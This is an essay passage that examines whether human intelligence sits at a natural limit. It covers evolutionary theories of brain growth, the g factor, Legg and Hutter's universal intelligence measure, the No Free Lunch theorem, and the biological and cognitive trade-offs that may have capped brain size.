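The idea that fruit was a fuel has some independent support. Buehler (2026), in *Sugar may have been a key ingredient in human evolution*, reports a study suggesting that sugars from fruit and honey helped to fuel brain growth in primates and early humans. Grabowski and colleagues found that their data were better explained by leaf-eaters' brains shrinking than by fruit-eaters' brains growing. Leaf-eaters' brains may have shrunk because leaf-eaters need a large gut, which uses energy that could otherwise go to the brain. But they may also have shrunk because leaf-eaters no longer had to find fruit, which would still support the foraging account.

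Diet and social life may be hard to separate even with better data. Chávez (2026), in *Dietary models of primate brain evolution omit the gut microbiome*, points out that the energy an animal gets from its food depends partly on its gut microbes, which animals pass to one another through social contact. Group size is also a crude measure of social complexity. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* notes that small, stable groups may demand different abilities than large groups do, and not necessarily lesser ones.

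Results from other animals are just as mixed. *Why big brains?* found that ecology shaped brain size in carnivores, but found support for both ecology and social life in primates. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* favored ecology in the group that includes octopuses and squid. By contrast, *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* found that more social wild fish had larger brains than less social members of the same species. *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades* cites a similar finding that olive baboons in larger groups had larger brains. Comparisons within a species avoid many of the differences between species, but they may show only that living with others affects how a brain grows, much as captive red deer grew larger antlers among rivals.

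Brain size is also only a rough guide to what an animal can do. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* instead tested how well macaques understand what others perceive or think. Species with relaxed societies did about as well as species with strict hierarchies.

If foraging was the main pressure, there is probably a level beyond which more intelligence stops being useful, because the food supply is limited. A monkey that already knows where every fruit tree in its range is, and when each one bears fruit, has no use for a memory that could hold more trees.

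The social account combines two needs with different implications. The first is keeping track of a group, which is a finite task, though it grows quickly with the group's size. A group of 150 contains 11,175 pairs of individuals, and one of 300 contains about four times as many. The second is outwitting the other members, which is open-ended, like the contests between rival males. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, suggests that cleverer animals form more complex groups, which would make keeping track harder. Dunbar's evidence is mostly about how many companions an animal has and doesn't distinguish between the two needs.

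### Attracting a mate

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that courtship played a large part in the evolution of human intelligence. On his account, wit, storytelling and art attracted mates much as the peacock's train does, and both men and women preferred partners who were good at them. This would explain why people put so much effort into activities that bring in no food.

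People of both sexes commonly say they want an intelligent partner, which helps his case. But they would also have reason to want one if intelligence helped to feed and protect children, so the preference does not show that courtship made human brains grow.

Comparisons with other primates have not settled the matter. Grabowski and colleagues cite an earlier study of 31 species, which suggested that brains were largest in monogamous species, where males usually compete less for mates. In their own analysis of monkeys and apes, relative brain size increased fastest where one male had several females and the animals did not live mainly on leaves, but the advantage of this mating system reversed when they left diet out. Neither result is a good test of Miller's idea, which depends more on both sexes being choosy about partners than on males fighting each other.

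Pinker considers runaway sexual selection unnecessary as an explanation, because reasoning has such clear practical advantages. Those advantages are a reason to do without Miller's explanation, but they aren't evidence against it. If Miller is right, human intelligence has no natural scale of the kind the argument needs, because a suitor gains by being more entertaining than other suitors, and no practical task limits how entertaining a suitor can be.

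### Learning from other people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on what people learn from one another. Groups accumulate techniques over many generations, until they know more than any one person could work out in a lifetime. Selection then favours people who are good at learning these techniques and at choosing whom to copy. Part of Henrich's evidence comes from European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations. The explorers didn't know how to find the food or make it safe to eat, though they were presumably no less intelligent than the locals.

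The comparative evidence for this account is modest. Grabowski and colleagues list an analysis of 186 primate species that linked brain size to social learning, as well as to lifespan and group size. Wartel and colleagues found no significant effect of innovation in any of their models, but innovation means inventing new behaviour, and Henrich's account is mainly about copying it.

Henrich and Pinker agree that knowledge and passing it on were important, but they differ over how much people work out for themselves. The armadillo hunt gives some support to each view. The hunters had probably learned the method of smoking out burrows from earlier generations, but the man with the vine may have thought of his trick on the spot. Pinker sees no need for a special theory in which genes and culture shaped each other, beyond the familiar point that an animal's behaviour changes the environment it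 evolves in.

Henrich's account implies that people need brains capable of learning enough of what their group knows, and that this need grows as the knowledge does. A group can limit the need by dividing the work among specialists or relying on better tools. Gershenson notes that individuals who leave some of their thinking to the group can lose some of their own ability.

This also makes it less puzzling that Stone Age skulls were about as large as modern ones, a fact that impressed Wallace. People have since gone from stone tools to aircraft with much the same brains, because each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. The size of one person's brain is therefore a poor guide to how much intelligence a society can use.

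### Adaptation or by-product?

Showing that intelligence is useful does not show that it is an adaptation. Reading, for example, is extremely useful but much too recent to have evolved for its present purpose. The human appendix is the opposite case, since Sterelny and Griffiths regard it as an adaptation for digesting cellulose that people no longer need.

A strict test requires that people differed in the trait and that children tended to inherit it from their parents. Those with more of it must have left more descendants because of the trait itself, not something that happened to accompany it. Finally, this advantage must be why the trait spread or persisted.

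The evidence that natural selection favored intelligence is indirect, because nobody can count the children of the cleverer people who lived 500,000 years ago. It is still fairly strong for intelligence as a whole. Brains use a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous, so it would be surprising if human brains had tripled in size without some benefit. The evidence is much weaker for particular abilities.

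The philosopher Stephen Downes criticises evolutionary psychologists on related grounds. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* (2015), he says their approach is closest to what Godfrey-Smith calls "explanatory adaptationism", roughly the view that the apparent design of living things is biology's central problem and that natural selection solves it. Downes thinks this is a poor way to organise research on human behaviour. Even if the view is right, it doesn't show which of our abilities selection favoured.

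Formal reasoning may well be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. On Pinker's own account, scientists use abilities that evolved for dealing with objects and people. Darwin made a similar suggestion in *The Descent of Man*, attributing the large human brain mainly to the early use of a simple language. If he was right, a brain that could handle language may also have been able to learn chess and law, although our ancestors never needed them.

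Some of the growth of the primate brain may have had little to do with reasoning. Techno-Science's *Das Sehen könnte das Gehirn der Primaten geprägt haben* describes a study of the inner surfaces of living and fossil primates' skulls. The study linked the expansion of the neocortex more closely to areas involved in vision than to independent growth of the frontal lobe, which helps with planning and decisions. However, skulls show only the brain's shape, not how its parts worked.

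Human reasoning in general need not be a by-product. The hunters' reasoning about smoke and burrows helped to feed them, and selection could have favoured it for that reason. But if mathematical ability is a by-product of abilities like these, selection never adjusted it to a need for mathematics. Its present level then depends on how much hunters needed to think about space, force and one another, and we have no reason to expect that to match the amount of mathematics worth doing.

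## Is intelligence one quantity that can be larger or smaller?

If selection improved people's ability to plan a hunt but never their ability to do algebra, the two abilities may have stopped at different levels for different reasons. In the argument for a natural scale, both are parts of a single quantity that a superintelligence would have more of than people do. Psychologists have found some evidence for such a quantity in people, but one that also covers squirrels and computers is much harder to define.

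### What test scores have in common

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 from studies of schoolchildren, and later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and reasoning about shapes. Spearman called whatever the scores have in common *g*, for "general". It usually accounts for a little under half of the differences between people on a varied set of tests.

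The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that this common factor need not be a single thing in the brain. Suppose the mind has no general ability, only 1,000 small, unrelated ones, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will then share about 250 abilities, half of what each one uses, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5.

Whatever causes *g*, it describes differences among the people who took the tests. Among cars of one model, those with better-maintained engines will probably be better at accelerating, climbing hills and towing, so we could rank them by general engine condition. But we couldn't use that ranking to judge whether a car is better than a boat. An IQ score likewise compares a person with others in their age group, with the average set at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points. The scale has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 is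 not twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70.

Machines may also get high scores in ways that people can't. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that a computer that was just a collection of programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and other common test questions might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Similarly, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests, but that scores on these tests at best go along with wider abilities "in one species".

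### A formula for intelligence in general

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent, and they started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be as simple as a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but it may be none or two if they are biased, which a clever player will notice after a few rounds.

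Their formula adds up an agent's success in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
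- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- Σ means that we add the results for all environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
- Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If one agent earns the full reward of 1 only in a 30-bit environment, and another earns 0.1 only in a 20-bit environment, the second agent scores about 100 times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, is at the top of the scale, but no computer could run it. Legg and Hutter aren't sure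 where people would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think that preferring the simpler answer is part of intelligence, so a test of intelligence should reward agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

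They certainly have a large effect. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones. Most possible problems therefore carry almost no weight in the measure, which also weakens Hoel's argument that every human would score low because people are very bad at most of them.

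The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. Changing the machine alters the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, but complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. On a machine with the rules of chess built in as a single short instruction, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would score far higher.

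Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without this restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large. They take any agent a computer could run, such as one that always does nothing, and build a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment in which any other behaviour leads to zero reward forever. On such machines the do-nothing agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". The machines in their proofs are contrived, but Leike and Hutter see no agreed way to identify a natural one.

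The definition is also hard to turn into a test, as Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, because no program can calculate K exactly. The formula gives every agent a single number, but only after somebody decides what counts as simple.

### Many abilities and no ladder

Other writers think the search for a single number is a mistake. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that if intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and that we have no evidence of such a ranking. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. Even if that overstates a squirrel's memory, some animals clearly beat people at particular mental tasks while doing much worse at others.

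The machines of the industrial revolution can run, lift and cut better than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly thinks artificial minds will likewise include many new kinds, each better than people at some things, and that we should call them different from us rather than smarter.

Kelly's own examples show that "smarter than humans" can mean something even if minds can't all be ranked on a single scale. He lists more than twenty possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, beginning with one that is like a human mind, only faster. It would do at least as well as a person at every task, and better when time is limited. Kelly doubts that anything except human-like tissue could produce very human-like thought. That may be a good reason to think nobody will build this mind, but the comparison is still meaningful.

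Tooby (2015) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any program that makes a mind clever at one kind of problem will make it stupid at other kinds. His reason is that the world is enormously complicated and a brain is tiny in comparison, so each of its programs has to be a shortcut that discards nearly all the available information. A program that recognises a face in any light, for example, does so by ignoring the light, which makes it useless for judging the time of day. Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence.

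But the law applies to single programs, and Tooby thinks a mind is a bundle of them. A larger bundle can handle more problems, though never all of them. The programs are hard to coordinate because each must switch on only when it helps, and they must be able to exchange information. Halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, Tooby once found his terror of falling interfering with his need to get to safety. He believes evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs and that engineers could add new ones without limit. His law is therefore a claim about how to build a more intelligent mind, and it sets no upper limit on how intelligent that mind could be.

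Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists, in much the sense Legg and Hutter use, but deny that it can be turned into one number without arbitrary choices. Anyone who tries must list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts and combine the results. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model gives a very different number. Using human abilities as the standard is also arbitrary, since people are good at learning languages and bad at abstract logic, and a species with the opposite strengths could choose a standard that suited it.

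Chilson and Schwitzgebel call artificial intelligence "strange" because it combines great strengths with failures that would astonish us in a person. An image-recognition program may be very reliable and still mislabel a picture after changes too small to see. They think such a mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot, as people do with optical illusions, whereas a single scale of intelligence would put the program far below us. They also would not infer broad ability from one impressive result. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and artificial minds work in different ways, even if machines become extremely good at most of what professors take pride in.

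### The No Free Lunch theorem

None of these writers has a proof that gains in one ability must bring losses in another. Some people think the No Free Lunch theorem comes close. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved it for methods that search for good solutions to a problem, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

Take a finite set of places to look and a finite set of values that each place might hold. A problem is a function f that assigns a value to every place. A search method looks in one place at a time, never twice in the same one, and can use the values it has already found to decide where to look next. Let d be any particular sequence of m values. Then for any two search methods a and b,

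Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where the sums run over all possible functions f, and P is the probability that the method finds exactly the sequence d in its first m looks. If every possible function is equally likely, both methods will therefore find each sequence of values equally often. Any score that depends only on the values found will have the same average for both.

Three boxes in a row are enough to show this. Boxes A, B and C can each contain a coin (1) or be empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and wants to find as many coins as possible. The searcher can use either of two methods, both of which start with A. The *neighbour method* is based on the assumption that adjacent boxes tend to be alike, so the searcher opens B next if A contains a coin and C if A is empty. The *contrary method* reverses these two choices.

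| Contents of A, B, C | Coins found by the neighbour method | Coins found by the contrary method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Each method finds an average of one coin. Opening two boxes at random would do just as well.

If the arrangements 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur and the other six are equally likely, adjacent boxes match more often than not. The neighbour method then finds 7 coins over the six arrangements, an average of 1.17, and the contrary method finds 5, an average of 0.83. The neighbour method would do worse than the contrary method on the two missing arrangements, but a searcher who never meets them loses nothing.

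Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods do equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the places always produces a function in the set. The six arrangements fail this test because shuffling 1, 1, 0 can produce 1, 0, 1, which is not one of them. They say that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to pass it.

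We need to know what the world's regularities are before we can use them to choose a method. If coins usually alternated with empty boxes, the contrary method would be the better one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses this point and adds that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. How well a method performs depends on how well it matches the problems it will face.

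### From search methods to minds

Hoel knows that the theorem counts all possible problems equally, and he doesn't base his argument on the mathematics. He sees the theorem as one example of a broader principle, that adapting anything to one purpose makes it worse for others. He uses his superorganism, fitter in every environment than the creatures that live there, to argue that the principle applies to evolution. A mutation that helps an animal in its present environment will often, and he thinks perhaps always, make it less fit for some other environment.

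He then applies this to minds, arguing that no single brain could play perfect Go, instantly pick out two matching pixels on a television screen, factor immense numbers, bluff at poker and plan world domination. As evidence, he notes that neural networks trained for one task were notoriously bad at others, and that in one comparison of programs that play computer games, none did well across the full selection.

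The theorem gives this principle very little support. Averaged over all possible problems, people, lizards and animals that act at random do equally well. In Wolpert's example, a scientist who always chose the method with the worst predictions so far would do as well, on average over all possible worlds, as one who chose the method with the best. Nobody concludes that scientists should choose methods that have predicted badly. People outperform lizards because the world has regularities that people are better at finding and using, and a machine might outperform people for the same reason.

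Legg and Hutter answer the objection in much the same way. Their measure gives simple environments more weight, so a theorem that assumes equal weights does not apply to it. They accept that someone might prove a different theorem that limits all agents a computer could run, but in 2007 they knew of none.

The theorem also leaves out how long a search takes. Wolpert and Macready count only the places a method examines, and say that measures such as clock time are outside the scope of their results. A mind that reasoned exactly as people do, but a thousand times as fast, would therefore not conflict with the theorem even if all possible problems were equally likely.

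Hoel's broader principle could still be true, since real minds do face trade-offs. Suppose a brain has a fixed 100 units of some resource to divide among ten tasks. It can give each task 10 units, and can then improve at one only by taking units from the others. A mind with 1,000 units faces the same trade-off. It would lose at poker to a specialist that spent all 1,000 units on poker, but it can give every task 100 units, ten times as much as the smaller brain can.

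A reader of Hoel's essay added that software may not have to settle on one compromise, because it can rearrange itself for each job. A computer can load a chess program and then replace it with one for weather forecasting, while an animal can't grow a thick coat for the morning and shed it by noon. Switching programs takes storage space and some time, and it works only if the computer can identify which program it needs, which is one of the problems Tooby describes.

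In a later note, Hoel accepts that single systems can now do well at several tasks without switching between separate modules, which he had expected them to need. This weakens one of his two observations about machines. If difficulty in moving from one task to another was evidence for the principle, a decrease in that difficulty should count against it. His case against superintelligence now depends more on the comparison with organisms.

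### Exceeding people without a single scale

People can expect superintelligence without believing that intelligence is a single quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say it isn't one in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar gap could open between machines and people.

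Some minds can be ranked by intelligence even if others can't. Suppose three minds get marks out of ten for memory, planning and social skill. The first gets 8, 2 and 5, the second 3, 9 and 4, and the third 9, 10 and 8. Whether the first is more intelligent than the second depends on how much memory counts compared with planning, and there may be no right answer. The third is ahead of both however we weight the marks, because it has the highest mark for every skill. Similarly, under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that earned more reward than another in every environment would have the higher score on any reference machine, because every weight is positive.

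With thousands of abilities instead of three, one mind will rarely be ahead on all of them. Even people don't beat chimpanzees at everything. In a well-known Japanese experiment, a young chimpanzee was better than university students at recalling the positions of numbers flashed on a screen, although people can catch up with practice. The chimpanzee's advantage makes little difference to the relative power of the two species. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also allows a few exceptions, since it requires superiority in practically every field. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that the gap between two minds can be very large even without a single scale of intelligence, though it doesn't show that anyone will build a superintelligent mind.

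The objection to a single scale is at least as much a problem for the idea that intelligence has a natural level. If intelligence is not one quantity, human intelligence has no single level that could have matched a need. Kelly's suggestion that we might already be at the maximum has this problem, and he makes it only after "setting aside" his own doubts about a single dimension. We can still ask whether each separate ability matches a need. A squirrel's memory for acorns may well be about as good as is worthwhile, given the number of acorns. Most people can barely multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and the demand for calculators suggests that better arithmetic would have been useful to them.

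## Why did human intelligence not grow further?

Biologists usually explain the limits of human intelligence by the resources a better brain would have taken from the rest of the body. Better mental arithmetic, for example, would have been useful to many people, but a brain that could do it might have needed more tissue, more energy or a longer childhood. Some psychologists add that improving one mental ability tends to harm another.

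### Energy

An adult's brain weighs about 1.4 kg, or 2% of body weight, and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. In other primates, the brain's share of energy is closer to 10%. Someone who uses 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest therefore uses about 300 on the brain. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10% larger would need another 30 kilocalories a day, about a third of a banana. A brain twice as large would need another 300, which a forager would have had to find even in the worst season.

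The brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's energy use peaks around age five, when it equals about 66% of the body's resting energy use. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, probably because the brain leaves less energy for growth.

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis* to explain how human ancestors could support a brain that uses so much energy. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is only about 60% as heavy as we would expect for a primate of our size. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that richer food, such as meat, allowed the gut to shrink and freed energy for the brain.

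Later tests have not supported a general trade-off between brain and gut. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler (2011) compared 100 species of mammal, including 23 primates, and found that those with larger brains did not have smaller guts after correcting for fat-free body mass. Mammals with larger brains did tend to carry less fat, which suggests that a large brain and a store of fat are alternative ways to survive a shortage of food. Experiments on guppies give the hypothesis more support, since fish bred for larger brains evolved smaller guts.

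Humans also seem to have increased their total energy use. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos of the same body size. That is more than enough to run a human brain, though people have to find the extra food. The evidence against Aiello and Wheeler therefore concerns where the brain's energy came from, not how much it needs.

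### Birth and childhood

A baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. The usual explanation, which Hills and Hertwig use as their model of an evolutionary trade-off, is that a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient. If so, the trade-off between easy births and efficient walking limits the size of the newborn's brain.

In 2012, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged this explanation, arguing that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother can supply, since a pregnant woman already uses about twice as much energy as her body needs at rest. They also calculated that a pelvis only about 3 cm wider would let babies be born with brains as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's, and some women already have pelvises that large. Anna Warrener and colleagues later measured people walking and running and found that those with wider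 hips did not use more energy.

A wide pelvis may have other disadvantages, since a wider opening would put more strain on the muscles at the bottom of the pelvis that hold up the organs. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether the pelvis, the mother's energy supply or both limit the size of a baby's head.

Birth restricts adult intelligence only indirectly, because most human brain growth happens afterward. A human newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% in chimpanzees. Selection could have produced a larger adult brain by prolonging growth after birth, but children would then have depended on their parents for longer.

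Human childhood is already long, and if it were longer, more children would die before they could reproduce. If 2% of them died each year, a five-year delay would leave about 10% fewer alive to breed. Each survivor would then need about 11% more offspring to make up the loss, and more still to offset the disadvantage of starting later.

### Signals, wiring and noise

A brain can become larger without becoming proportionally better, because its parts have to communicate. Many of the brain's nerve fibres carry signals at less than 10 metres a second. Even at that speed, a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 cm long, and would take 30 to cross one twice as long. Thicker fibres are faster but take up much more space. In fibres without an insulating sheath, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed requires a fibre four times as thick, with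 sixteen times the cross-sectional area.

The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of neurons. A thousand neurons can form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand can form almost two million. Brains avoid most of this growth by connecting each neuron to only a small fraction of the others. Still, in 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammals and found that a species with twice as much grey matter, which holds most of the brain's cell bodies, typically has about 2.3 times as much white matter, which is mostly long-distance wiring.

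Making the brain's parts smaller would shorten the distances between them, but random noise limits how thin nerve fibres can be. A neuron fires when channels in its membrane open and let charged atoms through, and channels sometimes open by chance. One stray opening makes no difference in a thick fibre, but Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that it can set off a false signal in fibres thinner than about 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest fibres in real brains are already about that thick.

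These limits probably didn't stop the human brain at its present size. The neurobiologist Michel Hofman estimated in 2001 that a brain built like ours would reach its greatest processing power at two to three times our brain's size. Beyond that, longer delays and extra wiring would outweigh the benefit of more neurons. His model is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, our brains are well below the physical limit, and energy and childhood are more likely causes.

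### Too much focus

Hills and Hertwig describe two kinds of trade-off within the mind itself. In the first, too much of an ability harms performance on the task it is meant to help with. Their example is attention. Someone picking berries finds them more slowly the longer they stay at one bush, but moving to another takes time, so they have to decide when to leave. Hills and Hertwig think many mental tasks have the same structure, such as deciding when to give up on one approach to a problem and try another.

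In their worked example, someone who spends t seconds on a task earns a total of 1 − e^(−0.6t), then needs five seconds to switch to the next. The payoff per second is

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5).

The average reward per second over the whole cycle of working and switching is 0.075 if the person leaves the task after 1 second and 0.067 if they stay for 10. It peaks at about 0.104 if they leave after about 2.9 seconds, when the task starts to yield less per second than this average. A drug that made people concentrate for longer would therefore help someone who gives up after 1 second but harm someone who already leaves at the right time.

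The example explains why longer concentration isn't always better, but length of concentration is a setting, like the temperature of an oven, and the best setting depends on the job. If switching took 20 seconds, the best time to leave would be after 4.6. Greater intelligence would more plausibly mean working faster, or choosing the moment to leave more accurately. Changing the speeds in Hills and Hertwig's formula shows how much that could help:

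| Mind | Best time to leave a task | Payoff per second |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 2.9 seconds | 0.104 |
| Works twice as fast | 1.9 seconds | 0.130 |
| Works and switches twice as fast | 1.5 seconds | 0.209 |

Each of these minds can focus too much, yet the faster ones do better. The first trade-off is therefore a good reason to doubt that a concentration drug will help everybody, but it does little to explain why people did not evolve to think faster.

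### What enhancement drugs do

Hills and Hertwig support the model with experiments on stimulants. In one, the sleep-disorder drug modafinil improved the performance of students with lower IQs but not of those with higher IQs. In another, with only 16 participants, amphetamine raised weak performers' scores on a word puzzle and lowered those of strong performers.

Such results can arise partly by chance. People who are unlucky on the day they take a placebo will probably do better on the day they take the drug, even if the drug does nothing, and people who are lucky on the placebo day will probably do worse. The smaller the trial, the harder it is to distinguish this from a real effect of the drug.

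Later reviews found that the average benefits were small. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials on healthy adults and found an improvement of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin), 0.12 for modafinil and no clear effect for amphetamine. But Ruairidh Battleday and Anna-Katharine Brem, who reviewed 24 studies of modafinil in 2015, concluded that it helped more consistently on complex tasks than on simple ones and had few side effects. These results are somewhat better than we would expect if every enhancement upset a finely balanced system.

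Two later trials fit the attention model well. Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before timed games. The players spent longer on their moves when taking the stimulants and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded those games, modafinil and methylphenidate seemed to improve the players' results. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. They worked longer and tried more combinations on methylphenidate, modafinil or amphetamine than on a placebo, but chose their moves less well. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

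These drugs mostly change how alert and persistent people are. They do not add neurons or let people hold a more complicated idea in mind. Their modest benefits suggest that selection has set human alertness reasonably well, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a better-built brain would have been useful.

### Gains in one ability, losses in another

The second trade-off is between abilities. Suppose two abilities share ten units of some resource, and each contributes the square root of its share to fitness. The best division is five units each. Moving two units from the second ability to the first raises the first ability's contribution by 0.41 and lowers the second's by 0.50. Moving four instead raises the first by 0.76 and lowers the second by 1.24.

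The losses exceed the gains because returns diminish. The growing ability is already well supplied, so each added unit helps it less, while each unit taken from the other ability does more harm than the last. Hills and Hertwig say that any trait at a stable evolutionary optimum must show this asymmetry, since otherwise selection would keep changing it. If the growing ability had started with only two units and the other with eight, moving one unit to the growing ability would have raised fitness.

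The asymmetry applies to moving resources between abilities, not to adding more resources. The losses involved are also losses in fitness, so a modern accountant might gladly trade some ability to track animals for a better memory for figures.

The best evidence for this trade-off may come from mice. Hills and Hertwig mention that mice learned better when researchers increased the activity of a gene for one type of brain receptor, and they ask why no natural population has evolved the same change. Later experiments found that the altered mice also suffered more from lasting pain, which suggests one reason.

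Their human examples are weaker. They describe Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades and found almost unlimited. Shereshevsky had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. He once memorised a table of numbers without noticing that each number was one more than the number above it. But he was one man, and he had an unusually strong mixing of the senses, so his difficulties may not have come from his memory. In 2003, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues examined ten people with outstanding memories and found them much like other people in general ability. Most of them had learned to memorise items by imagining them placed along a route.

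Hills and Hertwig suggest that their clearest evidence may be savants, who combine a spectacular skill with a disability. They note that magnetic stimulation of the brain can produce savant-like skills in healthy volunteers. But those experiments were small, and their results have been inconsistent. Savants also often practise their skill for thousands of hours, and most people with similar disabilities have no such skill.

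The least reliable example, which Hills and Hertwig present as established, is the hypothesis that selection for intelligence made Tay-Sachs and some other inherited diseases more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Nobody has shown that healthy carriers of the disease variants score higher on intelligence tests. Geneticists also have good evidence that the population was very small in the Middle Ages, so the variants could have become common by chance.

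The positive correlations between mental tests are evidence against the trade-off, but they don't disprove it. Every family has to choose how to divide its money, yet families with large houses often have expensive cars too, because some families have more money. Similarly, some people may have healthier brains overall. If so, the differences between people are more like differences in total resources than in how they divide them, and Hills and Hertwig's asymmetry doesn't explain what limits the total.

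### Could less ability have been better?

In *The Deformed Transformed*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey considers the possibility that people sometimes did better because they lacked an ability. He takes the idea from Nehemiah Grew, who wrote in 1701 that a race of giants would have relied on their strength and never invented machines. In Humphrey's account, a mutation removes a useful ability, and its bearers have to invent a substitute. The mutation then spreads because the substitute turns out to be worth more than what they lost.

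Humphrey's main example is memory. In an experiment by Donald Farrer, three chimpanzees saw a picture above a row of four others and had to touch the one that matched. There were 24 problems, and each row always had the same answer. Once the chimpanzees were choosing correctly 90% of the time, Farrer removed the picture at the top, and they did just as well. They had memorised the answer for each row without using the matching rule. Humphrey thinks people with poorer memories would have looked for the rule, which would also have helped them with new problems. He suggests that human ancestors lost a memory like the chimpanzees' and took up abstract thinking to compensate.

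He extends the idea more tentatively to intelligence. People who can solve every problem alone don't need to ask for help, so they may miss the friendship and cooperation that come with it. He mentions a police department in Connecticut that rejected an applicant whose IQ of 125 was above its preferred range of 95 to 115.

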